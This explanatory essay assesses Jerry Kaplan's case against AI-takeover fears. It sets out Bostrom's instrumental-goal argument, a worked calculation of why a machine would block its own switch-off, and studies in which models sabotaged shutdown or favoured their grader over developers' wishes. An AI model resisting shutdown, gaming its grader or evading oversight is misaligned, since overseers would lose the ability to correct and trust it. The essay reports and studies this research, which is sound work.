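# Jerry Kaplan's case against fears of an AI takeover

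## Who is Jerry Kaplan, and which fears was he answering?

Jerry Kaplan is an American computer scientist, entrepreneur and author who has argued since 2015 against the fear of an AI takeover, meaning a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, not people, hold decisive control. Most of the debate about takeover concerns superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Kaplan regards fear of a takeover as a distraction from nearer problems, and he has kept that view even as the technology has changed a great deal. In October 2026 he called the public debate "a real clown show" in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. He said the idea that AI systems will come alive, notice that people exploit them and wipe out humanity was "complete and absolute nonsense".

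He still thinks the technology can do harm. In the same interview he compared chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, but he treated AI agents as different. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running programs or using websites. The dangers he wants people to pay attention to include cybersecurity and product liability.

### Career and the expert systems boom

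Kaplan earned a doctorate in computer and information science from the University of Pennsylvania in 1979, one of the first awarded for work on AI. After two years as a researcher at Stanford, he co-founded Teknowledge, which sold expert systems to corporations. He later co-founded GO, which developed software for pen-operated tablet computers more than twenty years before the iPad, and Onsale, an online auction site that opened a few months before eBay. He now teaches about the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford.

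Teknowledge matters most for his later views. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as rules. Engineers interviewed the specialist, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and returned with questions when the program made mistakes. The standard success story was XCON, which turned customers' orders for the computer maker DEC into specifications for the factory. It started with 480 rules, and DEC estimated that it and a related program saved over $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals.

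The Japanese government's Fifth Generation Project aimed, among other things, to build computers that people could address in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and the leading promoter of expert systems, presented it as a major economic threat and called for massive public investment in response. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme promising self-driving military vehicles, but abandoned them at the end of 1987. Companies meanwhile found that programs meant to automate expertise needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this, and few firms could afford as many. The slump that followed, which researchers call the AI winter, lasted about two decades.

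Kaplan blames the collapse on technology that could not do what its sellers had promised. At a panel in October 2025, he said this and added that the AI industry then also rested on incorrect assumptions, as the Computer History Museum reported in *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* (2025). He answered the question in the title with "It's different just like last time." He expects the bubble to burst, with dire consequences for society.

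This history is a good reason to discount what sellers promise, but a weaker reason to think that very capable machines will not arrive. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, found that the hype of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow, commercially useful programs. The failure of that hype is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone can build a machine with the full range of human abilities. The cause of the failure also does not fully apply to today's systems. Writing and maintaining rules by hand was expensive, whereas today's systems come from machine learning, which extracts patterns from large amounts of data. A technology can also survive a crash among its companies. Online shopping continued after Onsale merged with the retailer Egghead in 1999 and the combined firm went bankrupt in 2001.

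Kaplan set out his views in four main texts:

- *Humans Need Not Apply* (2015), a book on what automation will do to work and on who will own the wealth it creates.
- *Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2016), a primer in question-and-answer form on the field's history and methods and the legal and social problems it raises.
- *AI’s PR Problem* (2017), a short magazine essay that traces much of the fear to the field's name.
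- *Generative Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2024), a companion primer on generative AI, meaning systems trained on very large collections of data that produce text, images, code and other material on request.

A fifth piece, his essay *Artificial Intelligence* in *Communications of the ACM*, packs most of the case into a few pages.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Kaplan was answering warnings that famous people had made within about nine months of one another. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote in *The Independent* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. That December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He reasoned that such a machine could redesign itself at an ever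 faster rate, while humans evolve slowly.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on Twitter in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at MIT, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." Kaplan replied in his 2017 essay that people should be careful with AI, but not because "we are summoning some mythical demon". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave a milder warning while answering questions on Reddit in January 2015. He wrote that machines would first do a lot of jobs for people, which should be positive if people managed it well, and that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He did not understand why some people were not concerned.

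Much of this drew on *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Gates and Musk both recommended it, as Brundage (2015) noted in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book. Musk also gave $10 million for AI safety research, including $1.5 million for a centre that Bostrom would direct.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom supplied the reasoning that the short public warnings left out. It runs in four steps:

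1. **Such machines are possible.** Engineers can copy software, edit it and give it more memory and processing power, none of which they can easily do with a brain. Bostrom therefore sees no reason for progress to stop at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to do the full range of mental tasks that people can do. He thinks the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. On dates he is cautious. He gives human-level machines a "fairly sizeable chance" by the middle of the century, and allows that they could come much sooner or much later.

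2. **They could improve quickly.** Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as a fraction: the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. At first human engineers supply the effort. Past a certain point the system does most of the work on itself, so that each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next one. If effort rises in proportion to ability and the difficulty stays constant, ability grows exponentially. Bostrom does not exclude a slow rise, but he thinks people should take a fast one seriously.

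3. **Their goals need not match ours.** More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A machine as clever as Einstein could have no aim except to count the blades of grass in a yard. Giving it a friendly goal is harder than it sounds, since a machine with the goal of making people smile could paralyse their faces into permanent grins.

4. **A mismatch could be catastrophic without any malice.** Very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps to reach another goal, as money helps to buy food. Acquiring resources is one example. Staying in operation is another, which is why a machine might resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources", Bostrom writes.

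The philosopher Nicholas Agar, a critic of Bostrom, compares the last step to spraying insecticide on ants on a kitchen bench. The person spraying probably does not hate the ants, but they are in the way. None of the four steps requires a machine to be conscious or to resent anybody, so Bostrom's story differs from the one Kaplan most often attacks, in which machines become conscious and rebel.

Bostrom's argument also has weak points, and much of the early doubt concerned his claim about speed. Brundage reports three objections to it. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly affects how fast it improves.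 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, suggested that machines might run into a wall of complexity that human intelligence may also face. Brundage agreed that the matter was unsettled but still thought Bostrom had shown that the risk deserved serious research.

Agar's own objection, in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), is that Bostrom's thought experiments show that people could do little *if* a superintelligence formed the goal of destroying them, but not that AI research is likely to produce a machine with such a goal. A case for delaying the research would need to show both.

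Both Musk and Bostrom have since shifted their positions. Musk is now building advanced AI through xAI, which he founded in 2023. Bostrom, in his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and argues that for people alive today even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting.

### Kaplan's reply about expertise

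Kaplan's quickest answer to the warnings was to question the expertise of the people who gave them. At a public event in New York in December 2016, transcribed as Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the host brought up Musk, Hawking and Gates. Kaplan called them "smart guys" and said that this was "not necessarily their forte". Hawking, he said, was a remarkable physicist but not a computer scientist, and was repeating what other people had told him. In his *Communications* essay, Kaplan similarly blames "respected public figures outside the field" for tolerating overblown press reports, and says that few AI researchers share the popular fear.

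Michael Kaufman, an audience member, objected that Kaplan had said Hawking and Musk were not experts but had not explained why superintelligence would not be a threat over the next hundred years. Kaplan replied that the celebrated successes in chess, quiz shows and Go had come from different tools for different problems, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that they led towards a superintelligent machine. Kaufman said nobody was claiming it would happen soon, and asked about 80 or 100 years from now. Kaplan answered that he could not say. "Maybe we will come up with something", he said, but it would have to be very different from the methods of the time.

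That concession brings him closer to Bostrom than his tone suggests, because Bostrom did not claim to know the date either. They disagree about whether an unknown date is a reason to start work now. A year before Kaplan's talk, Brundage had complained about critics who answered Gates and Musk by pointing to the limits of existing AI. He wrote that capable machines might be decades away, but that keeping them safe could still be hard enough to justify research in the meantime. Kaplan told Kaufman that it was "not something we should be worrying about", and gave no reason why preparation could wait.

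Still, the remark about expertise has some force. Many people took the warnings seriously because of who gave them, and skill in physics or rocketry is poor evidence of knowledge about software. The remark fits Hawking better than Gates, who spent his career in software. But it doesn't answer Bostrom's four steps, since none of them depends on anybody's reputation. Some of the alarm also came from within the field. One of Hawking's co-authors in May 2014 was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and Kaplan admits in his essay that "a few within the field" had encouraged the overblown reports.

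The balance of expert opinion has shifted since then. Bengio, one of the doubters in Brundage's review, signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. So did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. Other specialists still side with Kaplan, but he can no longer dismiss the fear as one that only amateurs hold.

### Three claims

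Kaplan's position rests on three claims. One is that the name "artificial intelligence" misleads because it encourages anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits, such as wishes or feelings, to something that is not human. He believes a duller name would have frightened almost nobody.

He also holds that machines have no goals of their own. "The plain fact is there is no 'they'", he writes in the *Communications* essay. If a machine does harm, Kaplan thinks its makers have designed it badly and should fix it, as they would fix a self-driving car that kept running people over. This is the claim that most directly opposes Bostrom, but their views are closer than they seem, because Bostrom's machine with the smile goal is also a design mistake. Bostrom worries that a superintelligent machine might not let anyone correct it.

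Kaplan also argues that work and wealth matter more than takeover. He does not predict permanent mass technological unemployment, the loss of work when machines take over tasks people used to earn a living from. New kinds of jobs followed earlier waves of automation, and he expects the same again. But the change can take a long time and cause serious hardship for the workers it displaces. He also told the New York audience that how a richer society divides its wealth is a "very important issue".

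## Did the name and the headlines create the fear?

Kaplan made his case against the name "artificial intelligence" most fully in *AI's PR Problem*, which *MIT Technology Review* put online on 3 March 2017 and ran again in a shorter version on 25 April. He notes that the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards, replaced expert needleworkers in the nineteenth century, but dressmakers and tailors kept their trade. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "calculator" was the title of a respected job. Companies now give away calculating machines as trinkets at trade shows. Kaplan compares chess programs and self-driving cars to these earlier machines. He writes that they do what people built them to do and are not becoming "more intelligent and ambitious".

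Kaplan gives two reasons why the public sees AI as stranger than it is. The first is that the field has no coherent theory, so people can't gauge progress, and anybody's description of an advance is as good as anybody else's. The loudest voices get the attention, and reports about killer robots go largely unchallenged. The second is the name "artificial intelligence", which he finds "spooky". He thinks that with a different name the field might seem as prosaic as operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and logistics. He suggests "anthropic computing", to cover biologically inspired computers, machines that mimic human form or abilities, and programs that deal with people in familiar ways. That is an odd choice for discouraging anthropomorphism, since "anthropic" comes from the Greek word for a human being.

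The April version keeps the loom and the name but drops the point about theory, which is the better of his two reasons. That point also works against Kaplan, because if nobody has a way to measure progress, he can't be sure that the machines are not getting smarter.

In his *Communications* essay, *Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*, Kaplan also blames the way companies show off their work. IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had a voice and manner that made it look pleased with its win. Kaplan thinks this made good television but led viewers to read too much into a real achievement.

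### Why McCarthy chose the name

The computer scientist John McCarthy named the field "artificial intelligence", and Kaplan later worked in the same laboratory at Stanford. Kaplan said in a January 2016 talk, transcribed as Carnegie Council's *Humans Need Not Apply* (2016), that McCarthy had explained the choice to him. McCarthy was a junior professor at Dartmouth College when he chose the name, and Norbert Wiener of MIT was world-famous for cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. McCarthy didn't want people to think he was just holding a cybernetics conference. Kaplan called the name one of the great marketing coups of all time, and "completely inadvertent". Later that year, in the conversation in New York that Carnegie Council also transcribed, he said that nobody would be worried if McCarthy had called the field "logical programming" or "symbolic systems".

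McCarthy confirmed the part about Wiener. In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1988) wrote that escaping cybernetics was "one of the reasons" for the term "artificial intelligence". He thought the focus of cybernetics on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to argue with him.

McCarthy had another reason for choosing the name, which Kaplan leaves out. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he recalls collecting papers for a book with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon wanted a modest title and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence, so the book became *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian. When he had to name the summer project, he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". He chose a bold name deliberately, though he may not have intended the public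 reaction. He wrote this account three decades later, however, and was more casual in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), where he said "I had to call it something" and that he had a vague feeling of having heard the phrase before.

The founding document is McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. Its main text doesn't explain the name or mention Wiener, but it shows that the name fitted the plan. It starts from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four authors hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. The proposal gave self-improvement its own heading almost sixty years before Hawking warned about it. "Logical programming"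 would have been a poor label for all this. The proposal also covered networks of artificial neurons, which two of the four had already worked on.

So a duller name would have hidden the ambition without removing it. Two of the founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who brought one of the few working programs to Dartmouth, called their work "complex information processing" for some years, McCarthy recalls. The name didn't make them more cautious. In 1958 they announced in the journal *Operations Research* that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that such machines would soon handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

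### Testing the claim

The fear is also older than the name. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers revolt and kill every human being but one. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He compared this to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters destroy their machines for fear of being overtaken.

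The name therefore can't have created the fear. It might still have attached an old fear to a branch of software engineering, and psychologists can test a claim of that kind. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran the most direct test. They gave 397 people, most of them in Britain, one of ten terms and no other information. The participants then rated statements such as that the thing "has intentions" or "is controllable by humans", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average scores for five of the terms:

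| Term | Human-like | Controllable |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 3.52 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 3.91 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.93 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.43 |
| Decision support system | 2.33 | 3.37 |

The first two rows support Kaplan. People attribute more of a mind to "artificial intelligence" than to a "computer program", and think it is harder to control. The last two rows fit his argument less well. "Decision support system" is a dull name, yet people rated it as human-like as AI and no easier to control. They also rated "sophisticated statistical model", which is similar to his "predictive analytics", no easier to control. Even for "artificial intelligence", the average participant leaned towards disagreeing that it had a mind and agreeing that humans could control it.

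The label also made no significant difference when the same people rated how well the systems would do thirteen tasks compared with a human, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. In a second experiment, with 622 people, Langer and colleagues described a system that either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated an employee's phone calls with customers. The task affected trust far more than the name did. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in "artificial intelligence" was 4.94 for assigning work and 2.48 for evaluating the employee, while trust in a "computer program" was 5.28 and 2.66.

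Kaplan also objects more broadly to language that makes machines sound like people. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of invented products, such as two legal advisers or two AI tutors. One description in each pair used human-sounding words and the other avoided them. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the humanised product, but in some cases the wording helped it. In the first round, 185 of 323 choices between two recommender systems went to the one whose description made it sound like a thinking being. That is a reason to worry about too much trust rather than panic.

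None of this measures fear of takeover directly. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they gave people in the United States seven or eight pages of articles about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems. Half read a version with human-sounding language, which said, for example, that models "behave in ways", and half read a version that said models "exhibit patterns" instead. The 815 people in the final sample answered questions before and after reading, including whether humans may one day be unable to turn advanced AI off. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of the wording on twelve of thirteen measures, including loss of control. It was inconclusive on the thirteenth, which asked whether AI will match human teachers.

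This counts against the idea that wording drives the fear, but it doesn't refute the claim about the name. Both versions of the text still used the term "AI", which every participant had presumably heard for years. A single reading session can't show the effect of decades of exposure. A proper test would need people who had never heard of artificial intelligence, and there are probably few of them.

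### The headlines

There is better evidence that alarming content changes minds. Hou and colleagues gave another group, 97 people in the final sample, articles that warned of catastrophe. These readers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, and the evidence for both changes was very strong. The result was inconclusive for fear of losing control of AI, which is the fear Kaplan wants to explain.

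Newspapers have supplied plenty of such material. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) summarises a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo of headlines before and after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The study found that coverage increased, became more negative, and often portrayed AI as opaque and beyond human control. The same review reports that most people worry less about extinction than about concrete concerns such as losing their jobs. It also cites Neri and Cozman, who argue that experts' public statements raise awareness of extinction risk. If they are right, Kaplan should direct some of his complaint at his own profession, as he partly does when he blames "a few within the field".

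He also thinks the headlines crowd out better subjects. He told the Carnegie Council audience that talk of robots rising up was "sucking all the oxygen out of the real issues". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about AI's present problems, so ordinary readers seem able to worry about both. The experiments don't show how newspapers divide their space or legislators their time.

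### Do the successes add up to general intelligence?

Kaplan's argument about the headlines is stronger than his argument about the name. He says the triumphs they report don't form a series. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible moves. Watson won *Jeopardy!*, other systems learned to drive, and in 2016 a Google program beat a leading Go champion. Engineers used different techniques each time. The Go program was not an improved Deep Blue, Kaplan points out, and even within one car the feature that beeps when the driver drifts out of lane works quite differently from the one that plans the route. He compares mistaking these systems for one machine getting cleverer to standing outside a kitchen full of gadgets and imagining an incredible mechanical chef inside.

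Kaplan also doubts that either of AI's two main approaches, manipulating symbols according to rules and machine learning, could be the basis of a universal theory of intelligence, because each is good at things the other does badly. The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche was also cautious about what the successes of neural networks meant. He argued in *Communications of the ACM* that they revealed more about the problems than about the networks. Some abilities that had looked complex could be achieved by fitting a mathematical function to data.

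Kaplan said most of this in New York when Michael Kaufman, the audience member who had asked for reasons, pressed him on superintelligence. He compared work on AGI to medieval attempts to turn lead into gold, which had a silly goal but probably produced some good chemistry. He also called it a "mistaken myth" that human intelligence is a linear scale. If there is no such scale, nobody can predict when machines will pass us by extending a trend line. Kaplan said he had no time to explain this, but the idea is close to Robin Hanson's objection that intelligence is a name for many separate skills.

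Kaplan admitted that he could not see a century or two ahead, but he said that expecting superintelligence from existing methods was like climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the Moon. He conceded that this was "just a judgment based on my experience". The tree comparison assumes what he needed to show, that existing methods would reach a limit short of superintelligence. Alchemy is also a risky comparison, because physicists have since turned minute amounts of lead into gold in particle accelerators.

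The point about the scale is a valid objection to any forecast that rests on a single curve. It is less reassuring about danger, because a machine could be hard to control without beating people on some overall measure. Beating them at a few things that matter, such as breaking into computers, persuasion and planning, would be enough.

The argument about different tools was largely right as a description of AI in 2016, but Kaplan had already noticed an exception. In his *Communications* essay, he says that machine learning can handle seemingly unrelated tasks, such as high-speed trading, following objects in videos and predicting the spread of disease. He writes that this is possible because those tasks often share certain features, above all enormous collections of digital examples. Generative AI met that condition for a huge range of tasks at once, because its training text covers most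 of the subjects people write about.

### What changed

By January 2024 Kaplan no longer saw AI as a kitchen full of single-purpose gadgets. He told *Publishers Weekly* that most AI systems of a few years earlier did specific jobs, whereas generative AI was "much more general". The same system could draft a college essay, explain how to change a flat tyre, write a legal brief and diagnose a medical condition. He called this a major advance.

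Results from late 2026 go much further. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard version, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that the same model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

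After this, it is no longer true that each success needs its own machine. Kaplan's forecast to Kaufman that superintelligence would need very different methods also looks weaker. These models are not superintelligent, but the step towards generality came from training neural networks on very large amounts of data, an approach Kaplan had described to the same audience.

Kaplan's argument about a single scale of intelligence has held up better. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In Anthropic's comparison, the same model scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work. A person who could do that mathematics would be unlikely to fail at four freelance jobs out of five, so it makes little sense to place the model at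 one point on a human scale. Kaplan's description of AI as a bag of tools also holds up a little. A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so the software around a model still makes a large difference.

Kaplan changed his mind about how general AI is, but not about the risk of a takeover. In 2016 he told Kaufman not to worry because the machines were fairly narrow, and in 2024 he gave *Publishers Weekly* a different reason, that they "don't want anything".

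## Can a machine that wants nothing take over?

When Kaplan said in 2024 that generative AI systems "don't want anything", he was returning to an argument he had used since at least January 2016. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines could take over only if they had desires of their own, such as resentment of the people who use them or a wish for power.
2. Machines have no desires.
3. Machines will therefore not take over.

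Kaplan told Publishers Weekly that "there is no 'they,' so 'they' are not coming for 'us.'"

He supports the second premise mostly with examples. In his 2017 essay, Kaplan imagined a car that can drive its owner to the office, and said the owner need not worry that it will sign up with Uber to earn petrol money during a staff meeting. A year earlier, he had told the Carnegie Council audience about a robot that folds laundry. He said it might be "incredibly intelligent" and know how its owner likes socks folded and not to put them away while the owner is asleep, but it would never wake up one day and long to play in the concert halls of Europe.

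In 2024 Kaplan applied the same reasoning to generative AI. He granted that these systems can seem human, since they can show empathy or lie to cover up their mistakes. He still thought it absurd that one would "inexplicably grow its own goals" and take over the world.

The laundry robot example is a good answer to films in which a machine becomes clever and then starts to want things, but not to Bostrom, who would agree with it. He worries about what a brilliant machine whose only aim is to fold laundry might do to get it folded.

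### Consciousness and empathy

Kaplan often treats the fear of takeover as a fear that machines will become conscious. In WNYC Studios' *Engineering Intelligence*, he described "strong AI" as the idea that intelligence is "magic pixie dust" that makes a machine suddenly aware. He told a Carnegie Council audience in January 2016 that nobody knows what consciousness is, and that there was no sign machines had it or probably ever would.

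Kaplan thinks people who ask whether a machine has "come alive" are really asking whether it deserves "the courtesy of our own empathy", or whether they may turn it off, kick it or enslave it. At the Carnegie Council event that December, he called this "fundamentally a religious question". He added that many people in Japan believe all physical objects have a spirit, and so respect robots in a way that Americans don't.

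This sensibly separates two questions that films confuse, but it weakens his case against takeover. If consciousness matters only to how people should treat a machine, people can't predict how a machine will behave from its lack of consciousness.

Two of Kaplan's own examples are robots that feel nothing but get people to act against their own interests. He said he could build a cute robot that would sit in Times Square with a little cup, beg for a dollar and collect money all day. "It's a vending machine", he said. He also imagined a robot that sells watches by pleading that its owners will cut its power if it misses its sales goal.

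### How a goal can do the work of a desire

The main reply to Kaplan is that the first premise is false even though machines have no desires. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system built to pursue almost any goal will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, unless its designers counteract this. Bostrom's account of instrumental goals develops the same idea. Russell gives the simplest illustration in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot whose job is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it has no survival instinct.

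Pulling the plug may therefore not work. Notre Dame Magazine's *Too Smart for Our Own Good?* explains that a sufficiently clever machine could disable that option. The article quotes Hawking's remark that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence".

Kaplan's Uber example is open to this reply. He says the car won't sign up to drive for Uber "unless you instruct it to". But suppose the owner tells it to cover its own running costs. Driving for Uber is an obvious way to do that, and the car could sign up without being specifically told to and without wanting money.

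Kaplan (2015) had already accepted much of this. In *Officer, arrest that robot!*, an excerpt from *Humans Need Not Apply*, he wrote that people, corporations and "synthetic intellects" (his term for machines that learn and act on their own experience) all have "a purpose or goal". He added that a synthetic intellect "will alter its behavior to achieve its objectives when it encounters obstacles". He meant this as a reason to think that punishment could deter a machine, but a person trying to switch the machine off would also be an obstacle to its objectives.

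Kaplan's comparison with corporations also counts against his first premise. A corporation has no feelings, yet it can pursue profit, hold power and do great damage. Kaplan could fairly answer that a corporation consists of people, who do have desires, but he brought up corporations to show that the law does not require an agent to be human or conscious.

The book apparently includes an example similar to the coffee robot. In a reader review on LibraryThing, David Wineberg reports that Kaplan asks who would be liable if a robot told to win a chess match arranged to bring down the opponent's plane. The robot would do this without any ill will toward the opponent.

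Suppose a machine scores 10 for finishing a task, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Preventing this would take time and effort, which would lower its score by 1. If the machine leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it prevents the switch-off, its score is 10 − 1 = 9. A program that picks the higher number will interfere with the switch, although nothing in the calculation represents fear or ambition.

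### HAL 9000 and the built-in rule

In December 2016, an audience member, Don Simmons, asked Kaplan about machines that do harmful things people can't control, like the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Kaplan's retelling, HAL wrongly predicts that a communications module will fail, and the crew decide to turn HAL off. HAL then concludes that its mission is so important that it should kill them.

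HAL, as Kaplan describes it, kills for the sake of an assigned mission. He found the premise "laughable" and asked how hard it would be for an engineer to build in rules that "Killing people is not a good idea" and that a machine must complete its mission within normal social conventions. His answer is that HAL's designers should have limited how it could pursue its mission, which is a different argument from the one about desires.

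The rule works in the calculation as well. Suppose the designers subtract 5 whenever the machine prevents a switch-off:

| | Leave the switch alone | Prevent the switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| With the rule | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 10 − 1 − 5 = 4 |

The machine now does better by leaving the switch alone, and any penalty above 1 would have been enough here. But the penalty needed depends on how much the task is worth. If the task is worth 40 instead of 10, leaving the switch alone gives 32, while preventing the switch-off gives 34 even after the penalty. An absolute ban would solve that problem, but the machine would then have to recognise everything that counts as preventing a switch-off, including talking the operator out of it.

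Russell instead proposes leaving the machine unsure of what people want. It would then take a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something wrong, and would have a reason of its own to allow the shutdown.

Kaplan did not think such rules were trivial to build. Earlier the same evening he had said that the field's greatest challenge over the next 10 to 20 years was to make its systems follow ordinary social conventions. He and Bostrom therefore agree that designers must supply the restraint, but they differ about what happens if the designers get it wrong. Kaplan regards this failure as "a design mistake" that engineers can repair. In the calculation, though, a machine without the rule scores higher by preventing the switch-off, and it might resist a repair for the same reason.

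### Does training instil the rule?

An engineer who writes a program by hand can type in a penalty of 5, but developers of modern AI systems can't set one so directly. They train a neural network on examples and scores, then test it to see what it has learned. The dispute between Kaplan and his opponents is now largely about whether training reliably instils the rule.

Kaplan recognised the difficulty in 2015 in *Officer, arrest that robot!*, where he describes a home robot that goes out to buy its owner a Frappuccino. The robot comes with general principles of behaviour and also learns by watching people. Without its owner's knowledge, it has recently seen a passer-by subdue a purse snatcher while a crowd cheered. On the way to Starbucks it sees a man take a woman's purse, wrestles him to the ground and calls the police. The man and woman are a married couple who were arguing over the car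 keys. Nobody had told the robot to tackle people, but it had drawn the wrong lesson from the passer-by's example.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) tested real AI models in a situation similar to the coffee robot's. They gave the models a series of simple tasks and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, even when told not to interfere. The researchers suspected that training had rewarded models more for getting around obstacles than for following instructions.

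Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They examined an earlier version of the experiment and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions explicitly prioritized allowing the shutdown over completing the tasks. On that reading, the models resisted because the instructions left unclear which order came first. Kaplan can fairly say that this looks like an easily fixed design mistake. His opponents can reply that the models interfered with a shutdown without any wish to live, which is the point of the coffee robot example.

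The clearest evidence of a goal that nobody intended comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. It examined reinforcement learning, training in which a grader scores a model's attempts and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would score one behavior highly but its users or developers wanted another, then observed which behavior it chose. Later versions chose the high-scoring behavior more often.

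This complicates Kaplan's remedy. Developers who penalise a model for preventing a switch-off hope it will learn to leave the switch alone, but a model that has learned to please its grader might do so only when it predicts that the grader would notice interference. When it predicted no penalty, the comparison would again be 9 against 8.

The experiment was limited to one run of one older model, which lacked the safety training developers would use to correct such a tendency. Siding with a grader also falls far short of seizing power, and the result gives no reason to think that the model felt anything.

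*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) further supports Kaplan's case. In experiments on older Claude models, Anthropic trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

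The most obvious method, training a model directly on cases like those in the test, did worse. It improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the model followed the rule. Even a score of zero on fictional dilemmas doesn't show how a model would act in a real one, with more at stake. Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers want. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that such training "often generalizes poorly".

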